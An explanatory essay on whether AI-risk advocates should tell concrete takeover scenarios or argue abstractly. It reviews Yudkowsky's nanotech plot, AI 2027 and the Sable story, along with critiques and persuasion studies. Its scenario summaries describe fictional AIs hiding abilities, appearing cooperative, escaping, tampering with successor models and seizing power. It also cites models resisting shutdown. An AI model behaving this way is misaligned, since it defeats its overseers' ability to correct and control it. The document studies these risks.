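# Should AI risk advocates describe specific catastrophes or stay vague?

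## What the choice is, and the arguments for each side

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Much of their worry concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Many of them expect the danger to come from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Anyone who warns about such a catastrophe has to decide how much to say about how it would happen. They can offer a concrete scenario, which is an invented account of a future AI catastrophe that names actors, steps and methods. Or they can make an abstract argument, which is a case for AI risk that doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen.

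People also use the word "concrete" for present harms and documented incidents. A present harm is damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as lost jobs or harm to children. A documented incident is a real event in which an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised. Advocates can be very specific about either without inventing a future scenario, so most of the arguments below do not apply to these cases.

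In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The warning didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, when it might happen, or who or what would be responsible, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

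A year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI since the early 2000s, had done the opposite and described a specific catastrophe in his essay "AGI Ruin". In his scenario, an AI gets onto the internet, orders biological materials by mail, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to combine them. The materials form a microscopic factory that builds tiny self-copying machines, which Yudkowsky named "diamondoid bacteria". The machines spread around the world and kill everyone in the same second.

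The same advocates can use both approaches. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with an open letter's call to make the threat a global priority, and they also spend a third of the book on an invented AI named Sable.

### The story as a lower bound

Yudkowsky calls his scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not a prediction of what will happen. If a human writer can describe a route that looks physically possible, something far smarter can do at least that well, and would probably do something the writer has not thought of.

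The plot is much older than the 2022 essay. Yudkowsky (2008) used it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a draft of which is dated 31 August 2006. In the chapter, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, has proteins made to order, and reaches advanced nanotechnology in about a week. Yudkowsky told readers that this was only a scenario he had thought of. An AI running a million times faster than a brain would have more than 19,000 subjective years in that week, and might well find a better way. He wrote that if one path was blocked, the AI would choose another.

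"AGI Ruin" points out that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein folding, which critics had doubted even a superintelligence could do. This is fair evidence that outsiders can be too quick to call a step impossible, though it concerns only the first step of the catastrophe scenario.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a four-stage AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers build an AI that can improve itself; it does so until it surpasses them; it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative; and it acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's mail-order plot as an illustration, but warned readers not to fixate on the details, since nobody could know them and a superintelligence would probably come up with a better plan. He also wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes in the book, as Miles Brundage pointed out in a review.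 *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the takeover chapter, listed "concrete AI paths to influence over world affairs" among the topics still needing research.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about a single AI. Other writers prefer a multipolar scenario, in which many AI systems and organisations cause humans to lose control.

An example described as a lower bound on what an AI could do is still open to the objection that it would not work. If that objection is right, the speaker loses that lower bound and is back to asserting that a smarter mind would find some way to cause a catastrophe.

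### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

Once a speaker names a method AI could use to cause a catastrophe, a listener can reject the case for AI risk because one step seems impossible or absurd. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement around AI risk, raised this implausibility objection about diamondoid bacteria, calling the idea "patently ridiculous".

A computational physicist who writes as titotal reported in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no matches on Google Scholar, and that its earliest use seemed to be a tweet from September 2021. Yudkowsky had apparently coined it. There was real research behind it on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place with a tiny mechanical tip. The Nanofactory Collaboration took this up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial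 nanofactories by 2030.

The group did not get far, and every item on its publication list was theoretical or computational. In one simulation, the tip was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the better of two designs failed four times out of five (a later paper reported that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time). The only experimental team to join, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few poorly resolved images of its surface, and switched to silicon. Titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, machines like those in Yudkowsky's story were at least 60 years away, if they ever came.

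That is a solid finding about the state of the research in 2023 but a much weaker one about superintelligence, because the estimate assumed no intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI). At the time, AI helped with titotal's own research mainly by doing a bit of coding and paperwork.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, pressed this point in the comments. He cared about whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He guessed at 50% for some sort of very powerful nanofactory and 5% for one made of diamondoid. titotal thought experiments would still be the bottleneck, because an AI would have to work at the pace of people in laboratories until they had built it an automated one. Kokotajlo thought that might take a year or two. Both said they were guessing.

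When a commenter asked whether "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" would have been acceptable, titotal said it would have been vastly better, because it would have accurately conveyed what Yudkowsky believed. So the expert critic was asking for less detail, because the damage had come from a scientific-sounding term with no science behind it.

Yudkowsky did change his wording, but in another direction. In a comment of 8 November 2023, he wrote that he had mostly shifted to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build such things. The new phrase was received even worse. Covalent bonds are strong links in which atoms share electrons, and ordinary bacteria are full of them. A second post by titotal, *Why Yudkowsky Is Wrong About Covalently Bonded Equivalents*, criticized the phrase, and Yudkowsky defended himself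 at length in the discussion. He argued that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint. Steel beams taped together are only as strong as the tape, and weak forces, which he compared to static cling, keep a protein in its folded shape. The public needs that simple picture before it can follow anything more exact.

A protein engineer in the thread thought the static-cling picture was plainly false but still captured something important. titotal answered with a correct two-sentence version, to show that a short explanation could be true. Another reply, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, objected that "strength" was too loose a word, since a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of protein. In the forum's list of his comments and replies, Yudkowsky withdrew one of his phrases about biology as "badly put".

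One drawback of the example is that it led to pages of argument about chemical bonds, which didn't settle whether AI is dangerous. titotal also suspected a selection effect, in which people who know some chemistry, or who simply search for the term, conclude that the speaker is talking nonsense and leave, while those who accept anything that sounds scientific stay. That suspicion isn't backed by numbers, but the mechanism is plausible.

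In a related thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, one commenter suggested engineered pandemics as a less exotic example than nanotechnology. Another had tried a pandemic story in fewer than ten conversations and found that it came across as less like science fiction. A participant who defended the nanotechnology version as their own argument rejected the substitution. They argued that a pandemic doesn't complete the argument, because an AI that kills everyone before it has its own manufacturing also kills the people who keep its computers running. They also worried that listeners would imagine a Hollywood film in which the humans beat the disease.

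### The chess argument

An advocate can also omit examples and argue only from the AI's superior skill. Most people playing Magnus Carlsen could not predict which moves would beat them, but could be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky made this point about Garry Kasparov in his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence". On this view, a listener who asks exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe is asking for the moves, when only the result matters.

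For chess, this is correct, and one can say how correct. The Elo rating system gives a player who is rated D points above the opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The confidence comes from the size of the lead, and players measure that lead over many games under the same rules.

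There is no such record for AI takeover. The argument depends on the assumptions that the AI's advantage would be very large and that skill decides the outcome, as it does in chess. Sceptics dispute both. Chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, whereas an AI starts without factories or an army, on computers that people own and can switch off. Even in chess, a grandmaster who gives away enough pieces will lose to a club player. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", accordingly distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world.

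Yudkowsky has argued that weaker minds do worse in more complicated domains, and has compared a contest between weaker and stronger minds to modern Russia invading the medieval world. A commenter, demirev, replied that extra intelligence might just as well hit diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain. In demirev's view, Russia would win because of its economy and infrastructure, and two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not get very far in the eleventh century.

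An advocate can answer that people will give AI systems the power they lack by putting them in charge of companies, laboratories and machines, because they are useful there. This doesn't seem far-fetched to me, but an advocate who gives this answer has started to describe a specific scenario.

### Multiplying steps and counting routes

Simple arithmetic supports the preference for vagueness. Under the conjunction rule, a story that needs several things to happen cannot be more probable than any one of them, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, then every step looks likely, but the whole story has a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%.

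If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a critic rules out one of them, the total falls only to about 37%. An advocate who loses an argument about one route, such as nanobots, can therefore say in good faith that the overall risk has hardly changed.

Independence carries a lot of weight here. It means that the failure of one route would tell us nothing about the others, and routes to AI takeover are surely not like that. They all need an AI that is capable enough, that acts against human wishes, and that nobody stops in time. Suppose that these shared conditions have a 10% chance of holding, and that each route then works half the time. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%. An objection to a shared condition therefore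 does far more damage than an objection to one route. titotal's point about slow experiments is partly of this kind, since it would hold up any plan that relied on new physical technology. (All the percentages in this example are made up. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

"Some route will work" is always at least as probable as any single route on the list, but people often judge the more specific claim to be more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and published experiments on it in 1983. They told participants about a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Experts made the same error. One group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a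 Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay "Burdensome Details" that every added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing, so each detail needs its own justification. An advocate who tells a vivid scenario without saying that it is one of many may make listeners more confident in it than they should be. The same detail can also lead a different listener to reject the advocate's case.

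### Karnofsky's middle course

In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers what would follow if AI systems were only about as capable as people. He is trying to avoid relying on exotic technology or unimaginable intelligence.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy. On the estimates he used in 2022, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies could do research, earn money, recruit human allies and gain control of equipment. If they set up their own servers somewhere the authorities couldn't easily reach, people would face a hostile population comparable in size to that of a large country, with no single off switch.

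The chess argument has to assume that AI has an advantage in skill. This argument relies instead on an advantage in numbers, which a reader can check. It still works only if the copies share an aim that conflicts with human wishes and cooperate on it without anyone noticing in time. titotal doubted this about Kokotajlo's million superintelligences and expected some to betray the rest. But these doubts are about how AI systems would behave, so a critic cannot base them on a chemistry textbook.

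Karnofsky later added stories in "How We Could Stumble Into AI Catastrophe" (2023), which sketches deliberately simplified futures where companies compete to deploy AI systems, notice misbehaviour, and train away whatever they can see. The systems then look safe enough to use everywhere, but some are not. Most of the detail is about managers and engineers making decisions under commercial pressure, and very little is about weapons, so readers who find a step implausible are at least disagreeing about something they have experience of.

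### What a vague warning leaves people to do

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that abstract arguments are no use to anyone who wants to act. They say that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and several more recent authors show that a catastrophe is conceivable but do not provide "action-relevant guidance". Unless AI takes off very abruptly, a policymaker could accept all of these arguments and still decide to wait for clearer signs.

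Dubber and Lazar instead focus on one path to catastrophe, in which military software agents plan and carry out cyber operations on their own and their makers lose control of them. This focus leads them to recommend that governments keep such agents away from rogue actors, research defences against them, and give critical infrastructure backups that do not depend on computers.

A writer on LessWrong quotes their complaint and agrees with it, except for the part about being able to wait. The writer argues that if the most likely ways for everyone to die are bioweapons, starvation or missile launches, people should be working on those. One commenter replied that they keep their own answers private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

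The complaint goes a little too far, because the abstract argument does support not building superintelligence, or not building it until people know how to control it. But a power company or a health ministry can't learn from it what to fix. How much that matters depends on the kind of AI. If the AI would choose another path whenever one was blocked, as Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, closing a single path achieves very little. Dubber and Lazar, however, are worried about agents that someone could assemble from tools close to those of 2025, and a power grid with manual controls might withstand them.

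## How readers received published scenarios

Dubber and Lazar made their warning concrete by focusing on one narrow path to catastrophe. Other writers have published whole future histories since 2019, and the comments, reviews and replies show which details readers criticize.

### Gradual and multipolar stories

In the sudden-takeover story, a single AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought this would probably not happen. His *What failure looks like* (2019) described a slower loss of control in two parts.

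In the first part, AI gets very good at reaching measurable goals, which drift away from what people care about. A police force that has to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They are hard to weed out because looking helpful is a good way to gain influence, so selecting systems that look helpful selects these too. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures in automated systems, and people can't regain control.

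Christiano's scenario left out the lone AI with a secret plan and a new weapon. He also warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". A reader objected that even a story this broad might not cover most of the risk, and listed several other possibilities. Christiano replied that he wanted a version close to business as usual, so that people could tell whether they rejected the risk altogether or only something that would make it worse, such as a war or very fast progress. Helping people find out where they disagree seems a better reason for telling a story than vividness.

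*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) also describes a catastrophe without a villain. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies and can't stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

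Critch then retold the story twice, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that adapt instead of falling behind, and the ending stayed the same. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Retelling the story handles the problem of burdensome detail better than a disclaimer does, because readers can see which steps the ending doesn't depend on.

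One commenter asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Another pointed out that the slow scenarios require a much worse failure of human coordination than the fast ones. Both objections are about firms and governments, and both bear on whether people would lose control, a question the dispute over diamondoid bacteria never addressed.

Christiano soon posted a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and labelled it more carefully. He told readers that in this story alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) was harder than he expected, society was more competent, and the outcome was worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

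Daniel Kokotajlo liked Christiano's stories but complained that they had no dates or durations and hardly any numbers. He included these in his own story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He thought that most stories start from an ending and work backwards, and he wanted to find out where events would lead. His story has no takeover. It stops in 2026 with useful AI assistants, a chip shortage, and an internet split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda.

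Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021. The story held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions: AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than in the story. (Kokotajlo also has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election.) Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, but readers can check the dates themselves.

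Stories like these were rare. When someone asked Christiano why in a question-and-answer thread, he guessed that people retreat to vaguer versions because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. He also suggested that it isn't clear what a finished story is for, and that many of the people most interested in the future expect very fast progress, which leaves less to describe. His last guess was that the work is slow and hard, and any story written in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to a reader with the right background. Christiano called this demoralising, especially when critics use the mistake to undermine the writer's whole view. Yudkowsky's experience with the chemists closely fits this last guess.

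### AI 2027

Kokotajlo had meant to continue his 2021 story as far as AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can), but he admitted in an introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had "chickened out". He tried again with a team in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and humanity loses everything, while in the "slowdown" ending, a committee cuts Agent-4 off in time.

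AI 2027 says that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so its authors tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, knowing that they were showing only one of many possible futures. They were aiming for accuracy, not recommending a policy. They wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and did it again. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

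The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, reported in a round-up of reactions that the scenario's website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks and that one long interview had 166,000 views. Team members spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who worries about AI even more than the authors do, called the scenario "quite a masterpiece".

AI 2027 drew specific objections, which its team had asked for. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee lock it out when it could surely see this coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research and poor at office politics, and added that readers who doubted this could treat the slowdown ending as the implausible one. Another critic, Steve Newman, noted that the team expected superintelligence to take about a hundred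 years without AI doing the research, and about one year with it. He argued that the forecast would fail if any part of the research did not speed up. The team endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that once an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, the only serious bottleneck left is computing power for experiments, and that better judgement about which experiments to run might make that power go a hundred times further. Kokotajlo and titotal had disagreed in much the same way about nanofactories, where the bottleneck in question was laboratory work rather than computing power.

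titotal went after the forecasting model behind the date. The model uses the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In one version, this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite number:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The forecast's curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever its starting point. The critic Peter Johnson had already changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for superhuman coding, with a median of 2035. He said that, by this model, even a sloth with an abacus would get there within a few years. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but replied that nobody should apply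 it to a sloth, that recent data suggested accelerating growth, and that the forecasters had relied more on a second method. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's critique for errors before it was published, accepted some of it, and promised changes.

This was a weakness in the case for the date in the scenario's title, but it has no bearing on whether a company would lose control of an AI like Agent-4.

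Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but was writing for himself, agreed with most of *AI 2027* but expected its date to cause trouble. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he called its events "unrealistically smooth" because each step was the most plausible next one. Real projects run into wars, tariffs and scandals, and such surprises more often cause delays than speed things up. A loss of control at the end of 2027 could therefore be the most likely single story even though the median date was 2030 or 2031.

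The authors made the same point with numbers. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, a scenario built from likely steps will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Including only likely steps makes each step believable, but it omits these sources of delay, so the scenario as a whole moves too fast.

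Harms predicted that people would later think the scenario had been wrong about speed, and wished its warning had been somewhere more visible than a footnote. He was right that readers would be confused. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Two months later the AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The team had stated its uncertainty from the start but was still explaining it most of a year later. A title without a year would probably have spared it much of this explaining.

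In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) argued that well-known scenarios, including *AI 2027*, give humanity fairly competent defenders, as if to persuade a sceptic who trusts institutions. He cited an incident at OpenAI in which a bug reversed a model's training signal and, while the team slept, the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. A much weaker AI might be enough to defeat people who make such mistakes. A commenter replied that Kokotajlo does not regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent. Still, Kendiukhov identified a problem for persuasive writers, who may have to show people behaving more sensibly than they really do to make a story believable.

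### How AI 2027 has compared with events

AI 2027 contained dates and quantities, so its authors could grade its predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had adapted the project's model in early 2025 and expected longer timelines. The company had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later one of its staff wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

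The authors' forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025, then back toward earlier ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the team's timelines had become slightly shorter still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

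The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that outperforms the best human AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The team calculated that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

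Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too fast. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. That might take data nobody has collected. But Christiano has moved a long way from the slow scenario he described in 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

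Readers who dismissed *AI 2027* in 2025 as too fast have a weaker case now. *AI 2027* has been roughly right about how quickly AI would speed up research, but that does not show whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a fictional AI called Sable, which a company named Galvanic trains by a new method. Galvanic's safeguards worked on earlier models, but Sable's thinking drifts into a form that they don't detect. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Copies of it escape, tamper with Galvanic's next model and secretly build up resources. Sable then creates a pandemic, and eventually everyone dies.

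Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that any guess about the exact path of the future is probably wrong. They told a story anyway to show how the abstract arguments in the first part of the book fit together, and because some people find the danger more real once they can picture it. They think ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they lacked the time and space. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write. They also left out the strangeness they expect from the real future, which would sound to us the way social media would have sounded to people in 1925. They call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Elsewhere on the site, they describe Sable's expansion as especially slow and comprehensible compared with other plausible versions.

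Reviewers disagreed about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, Ball (2025) called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and worse geopolitics. His main objection to the argument was that Yudkowsky and Soares explain how easily a much more advanced AI could kill everyone but skip over how anyone would develop such an AI and why safeguards would be bound to fail.

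Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She also worries about superintelligent AI, and she found the same gap. The Sable story relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it. Collier counted two sentences about this idea in the introduction and found no defence of it anywhere. If AI improves more gradually, people get more than one chance to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of her essay by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but she was not persuaded. She thought parts of the scenario sounded plausible. She teased the book for bringing back tiny machines with the strength of diamond, but her criticism did not depend on them.

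Collier notes that Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general readers, though they disagree with some details and are much less sure of its main premise. She suspects that people in the field are tempted to welcome anything that draws attention to the risk, but she thinks "details matter" because different takeover stories call for different policies. A single AI that improves itself in secret might justify the strict limits on computer chips that Yudkowsky and Soares want, while several competing AIs that improve over years would leave room for monitoring and research.

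### The charge of unfalsifiability

In their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accuse the book of offering unfalsifiable stories in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, includes the essay among the critiques in its reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

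Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer Mechanize, without naming it, on their page about the story. They write that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case", and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. So they don't offer the Sable story as evidence, and refuting it would not refute the book.

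One of the alternative openings on the page also makes the charge harder to answer. In it, AI spreads gradually through the economy for years and people patch each problem as it comes up, until one ordinary Tuesday the AI systems become able to push humanity aside. No observation before that Tuesday would count against this scenario. Collier made the related complaint that the authors' thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", because they cite facts about today's AI where those help and fall back on pure reasoning where they don't.

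A warning about an event that happens once can never be fully tested in advance, though it can still be true. Advocates can make it more testable by saying what they expect to see along the way. Kokotajlo's team did this, so it could later work out that progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a scenario that makes very few predictions about what happens before the end.

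### The video retelling

80,000 Hours retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video on its channel AI in Context and published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The list gives two reasons for nearly all of them, one of which was to simplify the plot. For instance, the video cuts a large set of mathematics problems and reduces a multi-wave pandemic to a simpler one.

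The other changes made Sable more like existing AI. In the book, Sable thinks mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words, and works as one mind across 200,000 processors. In the video, it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. The makers wanted viewers to see that a dangerous AI might not require a major breakthrough in design, only a more capable version of what companies already have. They stressed that they were not criticising the book's realism.

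The makers responded sensibly to the implausibility objection by keeping the story concrete and removing the parts that a sceptic could most easily call science fiction. This also partly answers Collier's complaint, since researchers could learn about a Sable that resembles current models by studying those models, although that is in tension with the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. The 80,000 Hours reading list has a section on how realistic the story is. It cites experiments in which real models resisted shutdown or schemed against their instructions, and viewers can check these without believing in Sable.

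Nobody in these cases measured what readers believed before and after reading. A count of almost a million website visits doesn't separate people who were convinced from those who scoffed or left after a paragraph, and most people who write reviews and long comments already had opinions about AI. Collier acknowledged at the start of her review that Yudkowsky and Soares had written for people who had never followed the debate, and that she couldn't begin to guess whether those people would find the book convincing.

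## What surveys and experiments show about persuasion

Researchers have tested whether warnings change people's minds by questioning readers and listeners before and after a warning, or by giving different warnings to different groups. Most of these warnings were far shorter than a published scenario.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some scholars of AI ethics object to extinction warnings, detailed or vague, as science fiction that advertises the power of the industry's products and distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Its listed authors,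 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. But in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the real harms come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

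*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. Either step could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, so that they rose together without one causing the other.

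In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that warnings about AI catastrophe draw people's attention away from present harms. They cite a 2023 essay by Bender and Alex Hanna as an example of this charge. Their three preregistered experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

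The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and there was no drop in the larger third experiment.

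This is good evidence that readers who start to worry about extinction don't stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But the critics also had institutions in mind, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A vivid scenario could dominate a meeting without changing anyone's answers on a survey. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gave one reason to think this could happen. The "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the danger very easy to talk about, the academic said, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

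### Jobs and children against extinction

Hoes and Gilardi let people worry about every risk at once, whereas *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between messages about different risks. The researchers support government regulation of catastrophic AI risks and wanted to know which messages would get the public to demand it. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition.

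Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and worst or second worst in most demographic groups, but they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

In the study's title, "concrete" means present harms and others close to people's daily lives. The study therefore compares subjects and does not test whether a detailed catastrophe story works better than a vague warning. The closest evidence it offers is the score for messages about weapons of mass destruction, which at least name a way for AI to kill many people. Those messages did modestly well and did better than messages about existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security in the news helped them.

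The method is also limited because when people rank messages, one must come last even if all of them are persuasive. And with only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's average a lot. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one of the messages that told a short story, in which someone describes an AI therapist that left them doubting what was real.

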